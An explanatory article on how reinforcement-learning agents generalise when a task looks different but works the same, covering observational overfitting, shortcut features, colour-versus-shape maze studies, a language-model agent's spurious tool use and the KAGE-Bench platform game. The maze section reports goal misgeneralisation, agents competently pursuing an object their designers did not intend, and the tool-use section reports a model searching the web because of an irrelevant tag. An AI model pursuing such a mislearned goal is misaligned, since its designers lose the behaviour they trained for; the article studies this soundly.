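# Generalisation when a task looks different but works the same

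## What changes and what stays the same

In machine learning, generalisation means performing well in situations that training did not include. One kind is performing well when a task looks different but works the same. A robot arm that has learned to sort parts under white light may fail under yellow light, even though the parts, bins and rules are the same. Researchers have studied such failures mainly in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error from numerical rewards, and more recently also in agents built on language models.

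An *agent* is whatever chooses the actions, such as a program that plays a video game, a controller for a robot arm or a language model working through a text adventure. At each step the agent receives an observation, takes an action and collects a reward. Training adjusts its policy, the rule that turns observations into actions, to maximise the total reward. An observation differs from the underlying situation. A game screen holds thousands of coloured pixels, but the only facts that matter for play may be the positions of the player and the obstacles.

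### The parts of a task

A wheeled robot is at a T-junction with a lamp on the wall ahead. It earns one point for turning left when the lamp is red or right when the lamp is green, and nothing for the wrong turn. After each turn the robot goes back to the junction, and a coin toss sets the next colour.

*A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes such tasks as partially observable Markov decision processes with seven components, (S, A, O, R, T, φ, p).

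| Symbol | Meaning | At the junction |
|---|---|---|
| S | the hidden states: the true situations on which effects and rewards depend | the point lies to the left, or to the right |
| A | the actions | turn left, turn right |
| T | the effects of actions: the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′ | one half for either state, whatever the robot did |
| R | the reward | 1 for a turn towards the point, otherwise 0 |
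| p | the probability of starting in each state | one half each |
| O | the possible observations | camera images |
| φ | the observation function, which turns a hidden state into what the agent perceives | "left" gives an image with a red lamp, "right" one with a green lamp |

The hidden states, the effects of actions and the rewards make up the task structure. A surface change swaps the observation function φ for another, φ′, and leaves the structure as it was:

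(S, A, O, R, T, φ, p) → (S, A, O′, R, T, φ′, p)

*KAGE-Bench* (Cherepanov, Zelezetsky and colleagues, 2026) presents a platform game whose appearance can change while its rules stay the same, and proves that a purely visual change can affect the score only by changing what the agent does in each hidden state. *Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs* (Zhang, Lyle and colleagues, 2020) gives everyday examples in which the physics stays the same: someone moves a robot's sensors, or the lighting in a room changes.

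Zhang and colleagues give "same structure" an exact meaning, taken from the older theory of bisimulation. Two states are bisimilar if every action brings the same expected reward in both and leads with the same probabilities to the same groups of equivalent states. Two environments share a structure if their states match one to one after all bisimilar states are merged. For a dishwashing robot, two kitchens with different wallpaper share a structure as long as the dishes stand in the same places and are equally dirty.

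Some changes alter how a task works. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the example of a heating controller. If the controller learned to hold a building at 22°C and must now hold it at 18°C, the reward has changed. If it must hold 22°C in a different building, the effects of its actions have changed, because the new building gains and loses heat differently. Appearances are a poor guide to which kind of change has taken place. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) altered Atari games by overwriting values in the console's memory. Recolouring the objects is a surface change. Halting all the cars in Freeway, a game in which a chicken must cross a road, changes the effects of actions and the difficulty, although any single frame could come from the old game. Colour changes barely affected agents that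 worked from a list of objects instead of raw pixels, but the same agents did much worse on most changes to the gameplay. An average over both kinds of change would have combined two different weaknesses in one figure.

Many benchmarks mix changes in appearance with changes to the task itself. Of the 55 test environments that Kirk and colleagues catalogued, 29 vary the observation function, but only 10 vary it alone. In the other 19, a drop in score could come from the new look or from a new layout, new physics or a new goal.

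### Nuisance changes and relabellings

Suppose someone repaints the junction wall from white to blue. Most pixels in the camera image change, but the lamp still shines red or green, and an agent that responds to the lamp has nothing new to learn. This is a nuisance change, meaning a surface change that leaves the cues identifying the hidden state present and recognisable.

Suppose instead that someone replaces the lamp with a screen that shows a triangle whenever the lamp would have been red and a circle whenever it would have been green. The task structure is again intact, but the old cues are gone, and nothing about a triangle suggests turning left. This is a relabelling, a surface change that replaces the identifying cues themselves, so the agent must learn or work out what the new cues mean.

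On its first trial after the relabelling, the agent can only guess, and will be right half the time. The outcome of that trial settles both meanings, provided the agent still has the structure (two states, one symbol for each, one correct turn for each). If a triangle appears and a left turn earns the point, the triangle means left and the circle must mean right. If the left turn earns nothing, the meanings are reversed. A *binding* is the link between an element of a known structure and the new sight, symbol or word that stands for it, so this one outcome fixes two bindings. An agent without the structure would have to learn about the circle separately.

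With n symbols and n meanings there are n! possible assignments, which is 2 for two symbols, 120 for five and 3,628,800 for ten. If all assignments are equally likely and nothing else hints at the right one, even a very capable agent can only guess before it receives feedback, so failure at this point is not evidence of a weak agent. A guess at the whole assignment succeeds with probability 1/n!, and on average it gets exactly one symbol right, however large n is.

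Feedback lets an agent learn new labels quickly. Suppose there are n symbols, each with a meaning that calls for a different action, and the agent tests one symbol at a time, learning only whether its action was right. The first symbol takes at most n − 1 trials, since the last remaining action needs no test. The next takes at most n − 2, and so on, for a total of at most n(n − 1)/2, or 45 trials for ten symbols. Most real relabellings also leave some clues in place. An object's position, movement or response to a push may reveal its role. In a grid that keeps its layout while its symbols are reshuffled, for example, a closed border of identical symbols is probably a wall.

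Theorists have found the same limit. *Provably efficient RL with Rich Observations via Latent State Decoding* (2019) introduced the block Markov decision process, in which every observation belongs to exactly one hidden state, so a perfect decoder from observations to states must exist. Zhang and colleagues extend the idea to a family of environments, each with its own observation function, and require that no observation stand for different states in different environments. Even then, they remark, the problem "can be made arbitrarily difficult" if the environments have no observations in common. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) goes further, calling generalisation potentially impossible unless the observation functions share some structure. Both works therefore concentrate on functions that overlap in a regular way, for instance by placing the features of the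 hidden state alongside irrelevant ones. The lamp beside the painted wall is such a case. The overlap has to lie in features, because an image with a blue wall is as new, pixel for pixel, as an image of a triangle.

The added condition also exposes a more damaging kind of relabelling, in which the old cues take on new roles. If red and green trade places at the junction, the trained robot turns the wrong way every time rather than half the time.

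In *Reasoning and Generalization in RL*, Wenke, Saunders and colleagues (2019) tested new and reused cues in a grid version of an animal experiment in which the subject needs a tool to get food out of a tube with a trap. One alteration gave the tool, trap, tube and exit new colours. Another swapped the tool's appearance with another object's. With a bonus for exploring, agents trained only on the original version solved it in all five runs but failed on every altered version that differed from it. After training on a mixture of alterations, agents solved about 40% of the tasks with swapped appearances and none of those with new colours alone. The 40% is somewhat inflated because the tool could also be "swapped" with itself, which left the task unchanged. A plausible reason for the difference is that training can cover the few possible swaps among four appearances, but not the endless supply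 of new colours.

Irpan and Song (2019) argue in *The Principle of Unchanged Optimality in Reinforcement Learning Generalization* that a fair benchmark needs a single policy that is optimal in all its training and test tasks. New wall textures satisfy this principle. A hidden change in gravity violates it for an agent that sees only the present moment, because the best action then depends on something the agent cannot perceive. Irpan and Song point out that a memory of past states and actions can restore the missing information. Memory also helps when the symbols at a junction are reassigned to different turns. No fixed rule from symbols to turns suits both assignments, but a policy that remembers which symbol it saw, which way it turned and what reward it received will be right from the second trial onwards, though it can still be wrong on the first.

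Monkeys can learn such a policy. *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016) recounts an experiment that the psychologist Harry Harlow published in 1949. Harlow offered a monkey two unfamiliar objects, one of which covered food, and repeated the choice over a set of trials, shuffling the objects' left and right positions. He then replaced both objects with new ones. After long practice with many pairs, the monkeys still chose arbitrarily on the first trial with a new pair, but made almost no errors after that. They had carried over a *schema*, a stored task structure without its bindings to particular objects. The same paper trained neural networks with memory on related choice problems, and performance fell to chance when the experimenters withheld the reward signal from the network's input. In *Abstraction for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Shanahan and Mitchell (2022) describe the general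 operation as matching a template to a situation by binding the template's actors and objects to actual ones. They add that nobody yet knew how to build a learning agent that did this in general.

An agent that does know the structure of a task must still learn which observations correspond to which parts of it, and theory can put a limit on how much practice this takes. Liu, Misra and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Sample-Efficient RL with Side Information about Latent Dynamics*, consider a robot that has the floor plan of a building but does not know which camera image belongs to which spot. Their algorithm first plans a route on the map and then learns, by moving about, to infer the robot's location from what it observes. They prove that the number of practice runs grows with the length of the task and the number of actions, but does not depend on the number of places in the building.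 The proof assumes that actions have the effect shown on the map more than half the time.

### Measuring the failure

A zero-shot test places the agent in the changed setting with no further training or practice. Adaptation is any improvement that comes from experience after the change, whether the agent continues training or just remembers what has happened. The boundary between the two depends on what counts as one test. Kirk and colleagues forbid all data from the test environments before the test begins, but they let a policy with memory adjust within a single episode, or one run from start to finish. If an episode at the junction has one turn, the best expected score after the relabelling is 50%. If it has ten, an agent with memory can expect half a point from the first turn and nine from the rest, or 95%, and the result still counts as zero-shot under their rules. A zero-shot score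 on a relabelled task is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how long the episodes were and what feedback they contained.

To compare training and test conditions, Kirk and colleagues attach to each version of a task a context c, a label such as a level number or a colour scheme, which stays fixed during an episode. The agent trains on one set of contexts and faces another at the test. In Procgen, a widely used suite of arcade games, it trains on 200 generated levels and the test draws on all of them, seen and unseen. A context may affect any component of the task except the actions; in a pure surface change it affects φ alone. The generalisation gap of a policy π is then the difference between its average returns, or total rewards, on the two sets:

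GenGap(π) = R(π, training contexts) − R(π, test contexts)

Dividing this absolute gap by the training score gives the relative gap. When Cherepanov and colleagues changed the backgrounds in their platform game, the average success rate fell from 0.90 to 0.42, an absolute gap of 0.48 and a relative gap of 53%. The relative gap makes it easier to compare agents with different training scores, but it doesn't work when scores can be zero or negative. Returns in that game are mostly negative, and Cherepanov and colleagues report the gap in return only in absolute terms.

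A small gap between training and test performance doesn't by itself show that an agent generalises. A robot that turns at random scores 50% both before and after the wall turns blue, so its gap is zero. Cherepanov and colleagues found that some small gaps in return arose because the agent had failed in both settings. Kirk and colleagues advise researchers to look first at performance in the test setting and use the gap as a supplement.

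For much of the field's history, researchers tested agents in the same environments they had trained them in. The standard benchmarks were Atari games and simulated bodies in the MuJoCo physics engine. When the training and test environments are identical, the gap between training and test performance is zero by definition. If one robot at the junction responds to the lamp and another responds to the tint the lamp casts on the white wall, both earn every point. More trials in front of the white wall won't tell them apart, but a single trial with the wall painted blue might.

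## Why training lets an agent rely on the wrong features

The tint on the junction wall is a *shortcut*, a feature that predicts the right action in training but has no part in the task structure. The reward does not favour the lamp over the tint. Whether an agent uses the tint depends on how prominent the tint is, on the network and its starting weights, and on what the training set contains.

### Observational overfitting

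Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, found such a shortcut in Sonic the Hedgehog, a video game in which the character runs through each level from left to right. Their agents trained on 47 levels and earned reward for horizontal progress. Saliency maps, which mark the parts of an image that most affect a network's output, highlighted the timer in the corner of the screen, along with clouds and background textures. The game runs the same way every time, so a given timer reading tends to go with a given place in the level. An agent that saw only the scoreboard and timer still reached the training target of 5,000 points. Covering that part of the screen during training raised the mean score on 11 unseen levels from 1,052 to 1,141 for one network and from 1,130 to 1,250 for another, with a standard deviation of 40 between runs. The gain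 is real but small, and the unseen levels also had new layouts, so the timer probably explains only part of the agents' difficulty with those levels.

An agent's own habits can create a shortcut. *Breaking Habits* (2025) discusses this as "policy confounding". A policy influences both what the agent has seen and what it will see next, so it produces correlations that hold only while the agent keeps to its routine. In Sonic, for example, the timer would no longer match the scenery if the agent paused for ten seconds.

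To study the failure without the complication of new layouts, Song and colleagues fixed a single control problem and displayed it through many observation functions, each of the form

φ_θ(s) = h(f(s), g_θ(s))

Here s is the hidden state and θ is the level number. The function f computes useful features by the same rule in every level, g_θ computes irrelevant features by a rule that changes with the level, and h combines the two, for example by placing them side by side. Because f and g_θ both take s as input, the irrelevant features can predict the right action within one level just as well as the useful ones. Earlier benchmarks with changing backgrounds mostly used backgrounds that were only loosely related to the agent's progress or unrelated to it.

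Changing θ is a nuisance change because the useful features, f, stay the same. The effects of actions and the rewards also stay the same, so a policy that uses only f gets the same score in every level. Any gap in score between training levels and unseen ones must therefore come from reliance on g_θ, which Song and colleagues call observational overfitting. Much of the later controlled work on surface changes uses this setup.

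Song and colleagues treat each level as a separate decision problem drawn from a distribution of problems. Bertoin and Rachelson (2022) disagree in *Local Feature Swapping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, arguing that the levels show the agent different aspects of a single problem. The disagreement doesn't affect any measurement, but on the second view observational overfitting is much the same as an image classifier's failure on new photographs. Bertoin and Rachelson's remedy is to shuffle neighbouring features inside the network during training.

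### Two features by hand

A small calculation shows how gradient descent, the standard procedure for training neural networks, can arrive at a shortcut. Let s be +1 when left is the correct turn at the junction and −1 when right is. The robot receives a useful feature equal to s and a colour feature equal to 3s, and computes

output = w₁ × (useful feature) + w₂ × (colour feature)

The agent turns left if the output is positive and right if it is negative. Training adjusts the weights w₁ and w₂ to minimise the squared error between the output and s. Since the output in training equals (w₁ + 3w₂)s, any weights with w₁ + 3w₂ = 1 give zero training error. These include (1, 0), which uses only the useful feature, and (0, ⅓), which uses only the colour.

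Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the size of its feature. If both weights start at zero, w₂ moves three times as far as w₁ at every step, so w₂ = 3w₁ throughout. Training stops when w₁ + 9w₁ = 1, which gives weights of 0.1 and 0.3. Nine tenths of the output comes from the colour. If the colour feature flips its sign, the output becomes 0.1s − 0.9s = −0.8s, and the robot turns the wrong way every time.

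If training contains both signs of the colour feature, the weights must satisfy both w₁ + 3w₂ = 1 and w₁ − 3w₂ = 1. The only solution is (1, 0), which ignores colour. This is the simplest example of how varied backgrounds help. But if only one example in a hundred has the flipped colour, the remaining reliance on colour shrinks about 280 times more slowly than the initial error, so the robot will keep most of that reliance if training stops early.

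The starting weights matter too. When the training examples have only one sign, gradient descent can move the weights only along the direction (1, 3), so the component of the starting weights perpendicular to that direction doesn't change.

| Starting weights | Colour in training | Final weights | Output in training | Output if the colour flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 3s | (0.1, 0.3) | s | −0.8s |
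| (0.9, −0.3) | 3s | (1, 0) | s | s |
| (−0.3, 0.1) | 3s | (−0.2, 0.4) | s | −1.4s |
| any | 3s and −3s | (1, 0) | s | s, for either sign |

The first three robots had the same training and all perform perfectly at the end of it, but only one withstands the change.

This shows that a learner can perform perfectly in training without relying on the right feature, even when that feature is available and sufficient. We can't predict from this what a deep network will do, because a deep network builds its own features as it learns, and nothing in it corresponds neatly to the 3 that makes the colour so prominent here. A reinforcement learner also has to discover good actions from rewards instead of being given the correct output.

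Song and colleagues proved a more general result for a one-step control problem. They assumed that the irrelevant features are as strong as the useful ones, and that the irrelevant features of different levels have nothing in common. Gradient descent from zero weights on m training levels then gives the useful features m/(m + 1) of their ideal weight, which is half after one level and ten elevenths after ten. Random starting weights add an error of the kind in the table. If the irrelevant features are three times as strong as the useful ones, as at the junction, the same reasoning gives m/(m + 9), so the robot needs nine levels to reach half the ideal weight. An entirely new irrelevant feature does less damage than a reversed one because the robot gives it no weight. The output is then too small but still has the right sign.

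### When larger networks did better

Song and colleagues then ran the construction on longer linear control problems, in which the policy multiplies the observation by a matrix to get the action. By default, the observation had 100 useful dimensions and 1,000 irrelevant ones. The generalisation gap grew roughly with the square root of the number of irrelevant dimensions. Adding linear layers to the policy, or widening them, reduced the gap. A stack of linear layers can compute only what a single linear layer can, so the extra layers must have changed which of the many perfect solutions gradient descent reached, an effect called implicit regularisation.

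Results varied more with nonlinear networks and simulated bodies. Greater width or depth often helped, but the benefit depended on the task and the type of artificial neuron, and some deep networks trained badly. In a memorisation test, Song and colleagues turned the states of a linear control problem into images and showed the networks only the irrelevant half. With no common features to learn, a network could succeed only by memorising each level's own code. The smallest of three image networks, with about 600,000 parameters, memorised 30 levels but not 50. The next, with 622,000, memorised two levels but not five, and the largest, with 823,000, could not memorise two. The order was reversed on ordinary tests of generalisation, where the largest network did best. The three networks also differ in design, so size alone may not be the cause.

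Song and colleagues ran a more realistic test on CoinRun, a 2018 platform game that generates its own levels and was once a standard benchmark of generalisation. They trained large image-classification networks on 100 levels with the same training settings, and rounded the scores to the nearest half point. Most networks scored 10.0 in training. On unseen levels, Inception-ResNet-v2 scored 6.5, ResNet-50 and the much deeper ResNet-152 both scored 5.5, and AlexNet scored 3.0. Networks with the same training score therefore lost 3.5 to 7 points on unseen levels, and more layers did not reliably help. CoinRun is weaker evidence about surface changes than the synthetic tasks are, because its levels differ in layout as well as appearance.

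A designer who knows which features are useful can withhold the rest. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an agent that balances a pole on a cart. Of the twelve available measurements, four were useful and eight were misleading, and the designers gave the agent only the useful four. When the other eight turned to noise, it performed as well as before, while a standard agent that had received all twelve did worse. Designers can't list the useful features in this way when the agent's input is camera images.

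### Colour, shape and the random seed

In 2022 Di Langosco and colleagues trained agents to reach a yellow line in a maze, then had them choose between a yellow gem and a red line. The agents generally chose the gem, as if they had learned the goal's colour and not its shape. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained over 1,000 agents to find out why.

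Ramanauskas and Şimşek first removed some flaws from the test. The software shrank each image before passing it to the agent, which made the line vanish about half the time but the gem only about a fifth of the time. They redrew both objects in pure colours and used small mazes without dead ends, which cut a training run from 40 hours of computing to 40 minutes. Most of their experiments trained 100 agents each, identical except for the *random seed*, the number that determines the network's starting weights and which mazes it trains on. Each agent then played 1,000 new mazes.

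The test changes more than the surface of the task, because the maze now holds two objects and nothing in training settles which of them is the goal. It shows which property of the yellow line an agent had been following. Ramanauskas and Şimşek measured competence and preference separately. Competence was the average time to reach either object, which was about 4 steps for a trained agent and 96 for one that moves at random. Preference was the share of mazes in which the agent reached a particular object first. Agents on their way to a yellow line stepped on a second, invisible object in about 20% of mazes, so a share of 80% counts as a full preference.

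When offered a red line or a yellow gem, most agents stayed competent and strongly preferred the gem, as in 2022. When the line was green, many agents preferred the line and others still preferred the gem. When the line was blue, some agents were no longer competent.

The explanation lies largely in how computers store colour. A digital image consists of three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue, and pure yellow is full red plus full green. An agent can therefore find a yellow line in either the red grid or the green grid, and earns the same reward either way. In a maze with a black background, an agent that uses only the green grid cannot see a red line, so it goes to the yellow gem and seems to be choosing by colour. A green line is identical in that grid to the yellow line from training, so the agent may well go to that line instead of the gem and seem to be choosing by shape. The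 choice of grid is arbitrary, and a new seed can change it, much as new starting weights changed the robots in the table. Machine-learning researchers call this *underspecification*, meaning that the training procedure does not determine which of several equally successful solutions the agent will learn.

The evidence for this account is good but incomplete. On black backgrounds, the agents split about evenly between a red line and a green one, although many had no strong preference. An agent's preference for green over red accounted for 56% of the variation in its preference for the yellow gem over the red line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek also trained 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background, where the line is visible in only one grid, and expected the arbitrary choice to disappear. But when given a yellow line and a red gem, these agents still split about evenly, and Ramanauskas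 and Şimşek have no explanation.

An agent can fail by losing its competence and wandering about until it bumps into something, or by keeping its competence but walking straight to an object its designer did not intend, which is *goal misgeneralisation*. Either failure can produce a low score, but they call for different responses, and goal misgeneralisation is harder to notice because the behaviour looks purposeful. Both occurred among 512 agents trained to reach a white line. One agent did worse than random movement when it had to choose between two lines in pure red, green or blue. Another was the only agent that competently preferred a white gem to a yellow line. Tests on a handful of seeds would probably have missed both.

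Brown and Young (2026) used a larger set of mazes in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* and found that shape usually influenced agents' choices more than colour did. This appears to conflict with the yellow gem result, but the two studies used different objects, images and networks, so neither supports a general rule about colour and shape. Brown and Young trained only one seed per agent, which is a weakness given the earlier study, although their main patterns recur across 108 agents with different goals.

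Their more distinctive finding is that agents trained on one goal and then another still tended to pursue features of the first. If the two goals had a feature in common, such as their colour, the agents came to value it more and learned less about the new feature. The two-feature calculation reproduces an extreme form of this effect. If the robot trains on the colour alone until w₂ = ⅓ and the useful feature is then added, no error remains to learn from, so w₁ stays at zero. Brown and Young also built a simple model in which ten values, one for each colour or shape, change by gradient ascent during simulated training. It predicted the choices of 298 agents better than a version that considered only the last goal. For these mazes, at least, a calculation similar to the one at the junction captures a good part of what deep networks learned.

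### A misleading tag in a prompt

Language-model agents can pick up shortcuts in the same way. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a seven-billion-parameter model to answer 500 factual questions and 500 mathematics problems, using a web search tool and a Python interpreter. They attached a tag to every factual question, such as a line resembling the label of a web index. The tag had no bearing on whether a question needed a search. After training, they made a surface change by attaching the tag to school-level mathematics problems. The model searched the web for 40.1% of these problems, compared with 0.9% without the tag.

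Answer accuracy barely changed in that case (83.0% with the tag and 84.4% without), so a test that graded only final answers would have missed the shortcut. With another cue, an instruction about answer format, accuracy on the same problems fell from 93.4% to 81.6%.

Yang and colleagues also varied what share of the training examples with the format instruction were factual questions. On a harder set of mathematics problems, the instruction raised the search rate by 21.7 percentage points when that share was 100%, by 12.1 at 90%, and by 11.7 at 80%. It had no effect at 70%. The two-feature robot would eventually drop its shortcut at any of these levels below 100%, but Yang and colleagues trained for only 30 steps. They used one seed per condition, so the exact threshold is uncertain.

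Programming tags attached to the mathematics problems did not cause a comparable overuse of Python. Yang and colleagues connect this to how much the agent improved during training. Its accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to 75%, while its accuracy in mathematics hardly changed. A model that has not learned to use a tool well has no successful habit for a tag to trigger. The meaning of the tag also mattered, since programming tags on factual questions raised the search rate by at most 3.5 points. To reduce the overuse of tools, Yang and colleagues had a second language model judge whether each tool call was necessary, and penalised the agent for unnecessary calls. This almost eliminated the effect of the search tags without lowering accuracy.

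### Atari games made easier

Most tests of robustness make a task harder, which lowers human scores too. Blüml and colleagues also made Atari games easier. Agents trained with several learning algorithms and network designs still performed much worse, while human players did not. The researchers conclude that the agents had consistently relied on shortcuts.

The variants of Boxing, Breakout and River Raid change only the colours on the screen, as does a version of Freeway with black cars. The variants of Pong and Kangaroo, and the version of Freeway with halted cars, change the game itself, so an agent can fail in them because of a shortcut that has nothing to do with colour. In ordinary Pong, for example, the opponent's paddle follows the ball, so an agent could steer by the paddle instead of the ball. That agent would fail against an opponent that stood still, even though every object looked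 the same as before. Its failure would be good evidence of a shortcut, but only the recoloured games can show whether an agent has trouble with a new appearance.

*HackAtari* (2024), which presents the first version of the software with 50 variations on 16 games, defines shortcut learning as the exploitation of superficial correlations in the training data and treats it as the same thing as goal misgeneralisation in reinforcement learning. The maze experiments are a reason to keep the terms separate, because a shortcut can also leave an agent with no effective behaviour at all. A lower score in Freeway could mean that the chicken moves purposefully towards the wrong place or that it hesitates at the roadside, and telling which requires a record of its movements. The comparison with people also needs some care, because a human player has known since childhood that a parked car is easier to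 get past than a moving one, whereas the agent had only encountered moving cars.

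## A platform game redrawn one visual feature at a time

When an agent fails in a recoloured game, the background, the lighting and the player's character may all look different at once, so an experimenter can't tell from the score which change caused the failure. Cherepanov and colleagues designed KAGE-Bench, a platform game with fixed rules, so that an experimenter can change one of these features at a time.

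### Earlier benchmarks

*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) introduced Procgen, a suite of 16 games. A new level can change a game's layout, background, graphics and enemy positions. In some games, agents needed as many as 10,000 training levels before they did equally well on unseen ones. This is good evidence of overfitting, but it can't show how much of the drop in performance on unseen levels comes from appearance.

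In *The Distracting Control Suite*, Stone, Ramirez and colleagues (2021) varied the camera position, object colours and background in six simulated control problems, such as making a two-legged figure walk, without changing the task or its physics. They first tested each change alone, on agents that had trained in plain scenes. With the size of a change measured from 0 to 1, the best methods lost half their score at a colour change of 0.6 or a camera change of 0.2. Blending less than 10% of an unfamiliar scene into the background had the same effect.

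These single tests identify a cause, but the benchmark that Stone and colleagues proposed for general use combines all three changes, and their effects interact. In one set of results for medium difficulty, changing only the camera left an agent with 45% of its normal score, changing only the colours left 71%, and changing only the backgrounds left 81%. If the effects were independent, the combination would leave about 26% (0.45 × 0.71 × 0.81). It left 11%, so the loss cannot simply be divided among the three causes. These agents also trained with the distractions present, so a low score may reflect difficulty in learning the task at all.

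Both teams measured how well an agent can do without seeing anything useful. Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on masked images, and in CoinRun these agents scored 5 out of a possible 10. Stone and colleagues turned the camera backwards. At medium difficulty with moving distractions, the methods they tested barely beat this blind baseline.

Isolating one feature at a time narrows what a benchmark tests. Yuan and colleagues designed *RL-ViGen* (2023) to be broader, arguing that isolated tasks and isolated kinds of change show only part of what an agent can do. *Sliding Puzzles Gym* (2025) is closer to KAGE-Bench. Its agents solve a sliding-tile puzzle whose tiles carry pieces of a picture, and the experimenter can enlarge the pool of pictures without changing how the tiles move.

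### The game and its 34 pairs

In KAGE-Bench, a character runs to the right over ground that rises and falls in steps. The agent receives one colour image of 128 by 128 pixels at a time and chooses any combination of left, right and jump. An episode lasts 500 time steps. With the software's default values, the reward at each time step is

reward = 0.2 × (new ground covered, in pixels) − 0.1 − 10 (if the agent jumps) − 5 (if the character makes no horizontal progress)

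A perfect run covers about 500 pixels, or one per time step. An episode counts as a success if the character covers 490, so the agent can waste only about ten time steps.

After a pilot study, Cherepanov and colleagues chose 34 pairs of training and test settings, sorted into six groups by visual feature. The two settings in a pair have the same physics and rewards and differ, with minor exceptions, in one visual parameter. Some pairs are easy, to check that the agents can play at all. For each pair, the researchers trained ten agents with different random seeds for 25 million time steps each. They used PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, with a small image network and no memory. The 340 runs took about 500 hours of graphics-processor time. The game can run at up to 33 million time steps per second on one processor, but training the network slowed this to about 52,000.

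### Averaging over what the agent sees

An agent that works from images has no rule for hidden states as such. It has a policy π(a | o), the probability of taking action a on seeing image o. The observation function supplies the missing link. Since some settings add random noise, let φ(o | s) be the probability that hidden state s produces image o. Averaging the agent's action probabilities over the images that a state can produce gives the *induced state policy*:

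π_φ(a | s) = Σₒ φ(o | s) π(a | o)

Suppose the point at the robot's junction lies to the left. The camera returns a clear image 90% of the time and one full of glare 10% of the time. The robot turns left with probability 0.95 when the image is clear and 0.5 when there is glare, so its overall probability of turning left is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.905. If a new lamp cover raises the share of glare to 60%, the probability falls to 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.68. The robot's network and the rules of the junction haven't changed, but the robot now behaves like one with a worse policy.

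The same reasoning extends to a whole episode. The next hidden state depends on the current state and the action, and the image has no influence except through the action. The probability of a particular course of events is therefore

p(s₀) × π_φ(a₀ | s₀) × T(s₁ | s₀, a₀) × π_φ(a₁ | s₁) × T(s₂ | s₁, a₁) × …

A surface change leaves p, T and the rewards alone, so φ enters this product only through π_φ. If J stands for the expected return, the gap between two appearances φ and φ′ is

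J(π, φ) − J(π, φ′) = J(π_φ) − J(π_φ′)

Both terms on the right describe policies acting in the same underlying game. If the agent behaves the same way in every hidden state, the gap is zero, so any gap must come from how the agent responds to the new images. The same is true of distance and success, which also depend only on what happens in the game.

When the game picks a background once per episode, the formula applies to each background separately, and the scores are averaged afterwards. Suppose an agent always runs when the background is red and always stands still when it is purple. If half the episodes are red, the agent finishes half of all episodes. Averaging its actions over both colours would instead describe an agent that runs half the time and never finishes. The proof also assumes that the agent has no memory, because an agent that remembers earlier images can act on more than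 the current one.

The result shows that the cause of a performance gap lies somewhere between the image and the agent's action. It doesn't show whether the agent had learned a shortcut or the new image lacked information that any player would need.

The published scores also don't quite match the theorem, which compares one policy with itself. Cherepanov and colleagues tested each agent about five times during training and kept the highest value of each measure, so the best training and test scores may come from different stages of a run, and thus from different policies. This inflates the test scores, because choosing the best stage requires access to the changed setting beforehand. The near-zero scores are more convincing as a result, since they mean that a typical run did badly at every stage, but the small gaps are less so, because an agent may have coped with the new appearance at one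 stage and lost the ability later.

### Success by visual feature

The success rates below are averages over the pairs in each group. The losses are relative to the training setting.

| What changes | Pairs | Success in training setting | Success in changed setting | Loss of success | Loss of distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's appearance | 5 | 0.76 | 0.60 | 21% | 2% |
| Distracting figures and shapes | 6 | 0.81 | 0.56 | 31% | 4% |
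| Background | 10 | 0.90 | 0.42 | 53% | 30% |
| Colour of the ground | 1 | 0.86 | 0.32 | 63% | 4% |
| Lighting effects | 3 | 0.82 | 0.16 | 80% | 21% |
| Filters | 9 | 0.83 | 0.11 | 87% | 12% |

Filters alter the whole image, for example by brightening it or adding noise. Two of them caused almost total failure even though they leave shapes largely intact. Removing all colour cut success from 1.00 to 0.02, and rotating every hue by 180 degrees cut it from 0.86 to 0.01. The agents had evidently come to depend on particular colours.

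Other filters may hide things the agent needs to see. One darkens the edges of the picture at a strength of 10, although a comment in the software suggests values between 0 and 1. It may black out the ground that the character is about to reach, which would make it more than a nuisance change. Training agents with this filter on would show whether the game was still playable, but none of the 34 pairs includes such a control.

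Turning the character from a teal circle into a pink one reduced success by 14%, while replacing it with a teal line reduced it by 30%. Changing both shape and colour reduced it by 31%, hardly more than changing the shape alone. Cherepanov and colleagues therefore overstate the result a little when they write, in a summary for general readers, that changing the character's look "barely matters".

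The effect of distractors depended on whether they looked like the hero. Adding background characters of 27 kinds made no difference when the hero was a skeleton. But when the hero was a teal circle, adding seven identical circles reduced success from 0.75 to 0.06. Part of this failure may be unavoidable for an agent that sees one still image at a time, because it can't use movement to tell which circle it controls.

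Random seeds add noise to all these comparisons. The nine filter pairs have the same training setting, "no filters", yet average success in it ranges from 0.60 to 1.00. The spread within each set of ten suggests that most agents learned to finish almost every episode while a few never learned the game. For example, a training score of 0.80 is consistent with eight agents that learned the game and two that didn't. A small difference between two pairs may therefore be due to chance differences between seeds.

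The ranking of the groups deserves even less weight. Cherepanov and colleagues chose the pairs after seeing how a PPO agent performed in the pilot study, and they warn that other agents may produce a different order. One group contains a single pair. The average of 0.42 for backgrounds, the largest group, doesn't describe a typical result.

### Black backgrounds and varied ones

Test success averaged about 0.03 in the five background pairs where agents trained on black, and about 0.83 in the other five. Seven of the ten pairs appear below. The other three repeat comparisons with a skeleton as the character, and their results are similar.

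| Background in training | Background in test | Success in training setting | Success in changed setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Purple | 0.90 | 0.07 |
| Black | Purple, lime or indigo | 0.90 | 0.01 |
| Black | Random noise | 0.90 | 0.01 |
| Black | Any of 128 images | 0.90 | 0.06 |
| Red, green or blue | Purple, lime or indigo | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| One image | A different image | 0.94 | 0.85 |
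| Three images | A different image | 0.77 | 0.78 |

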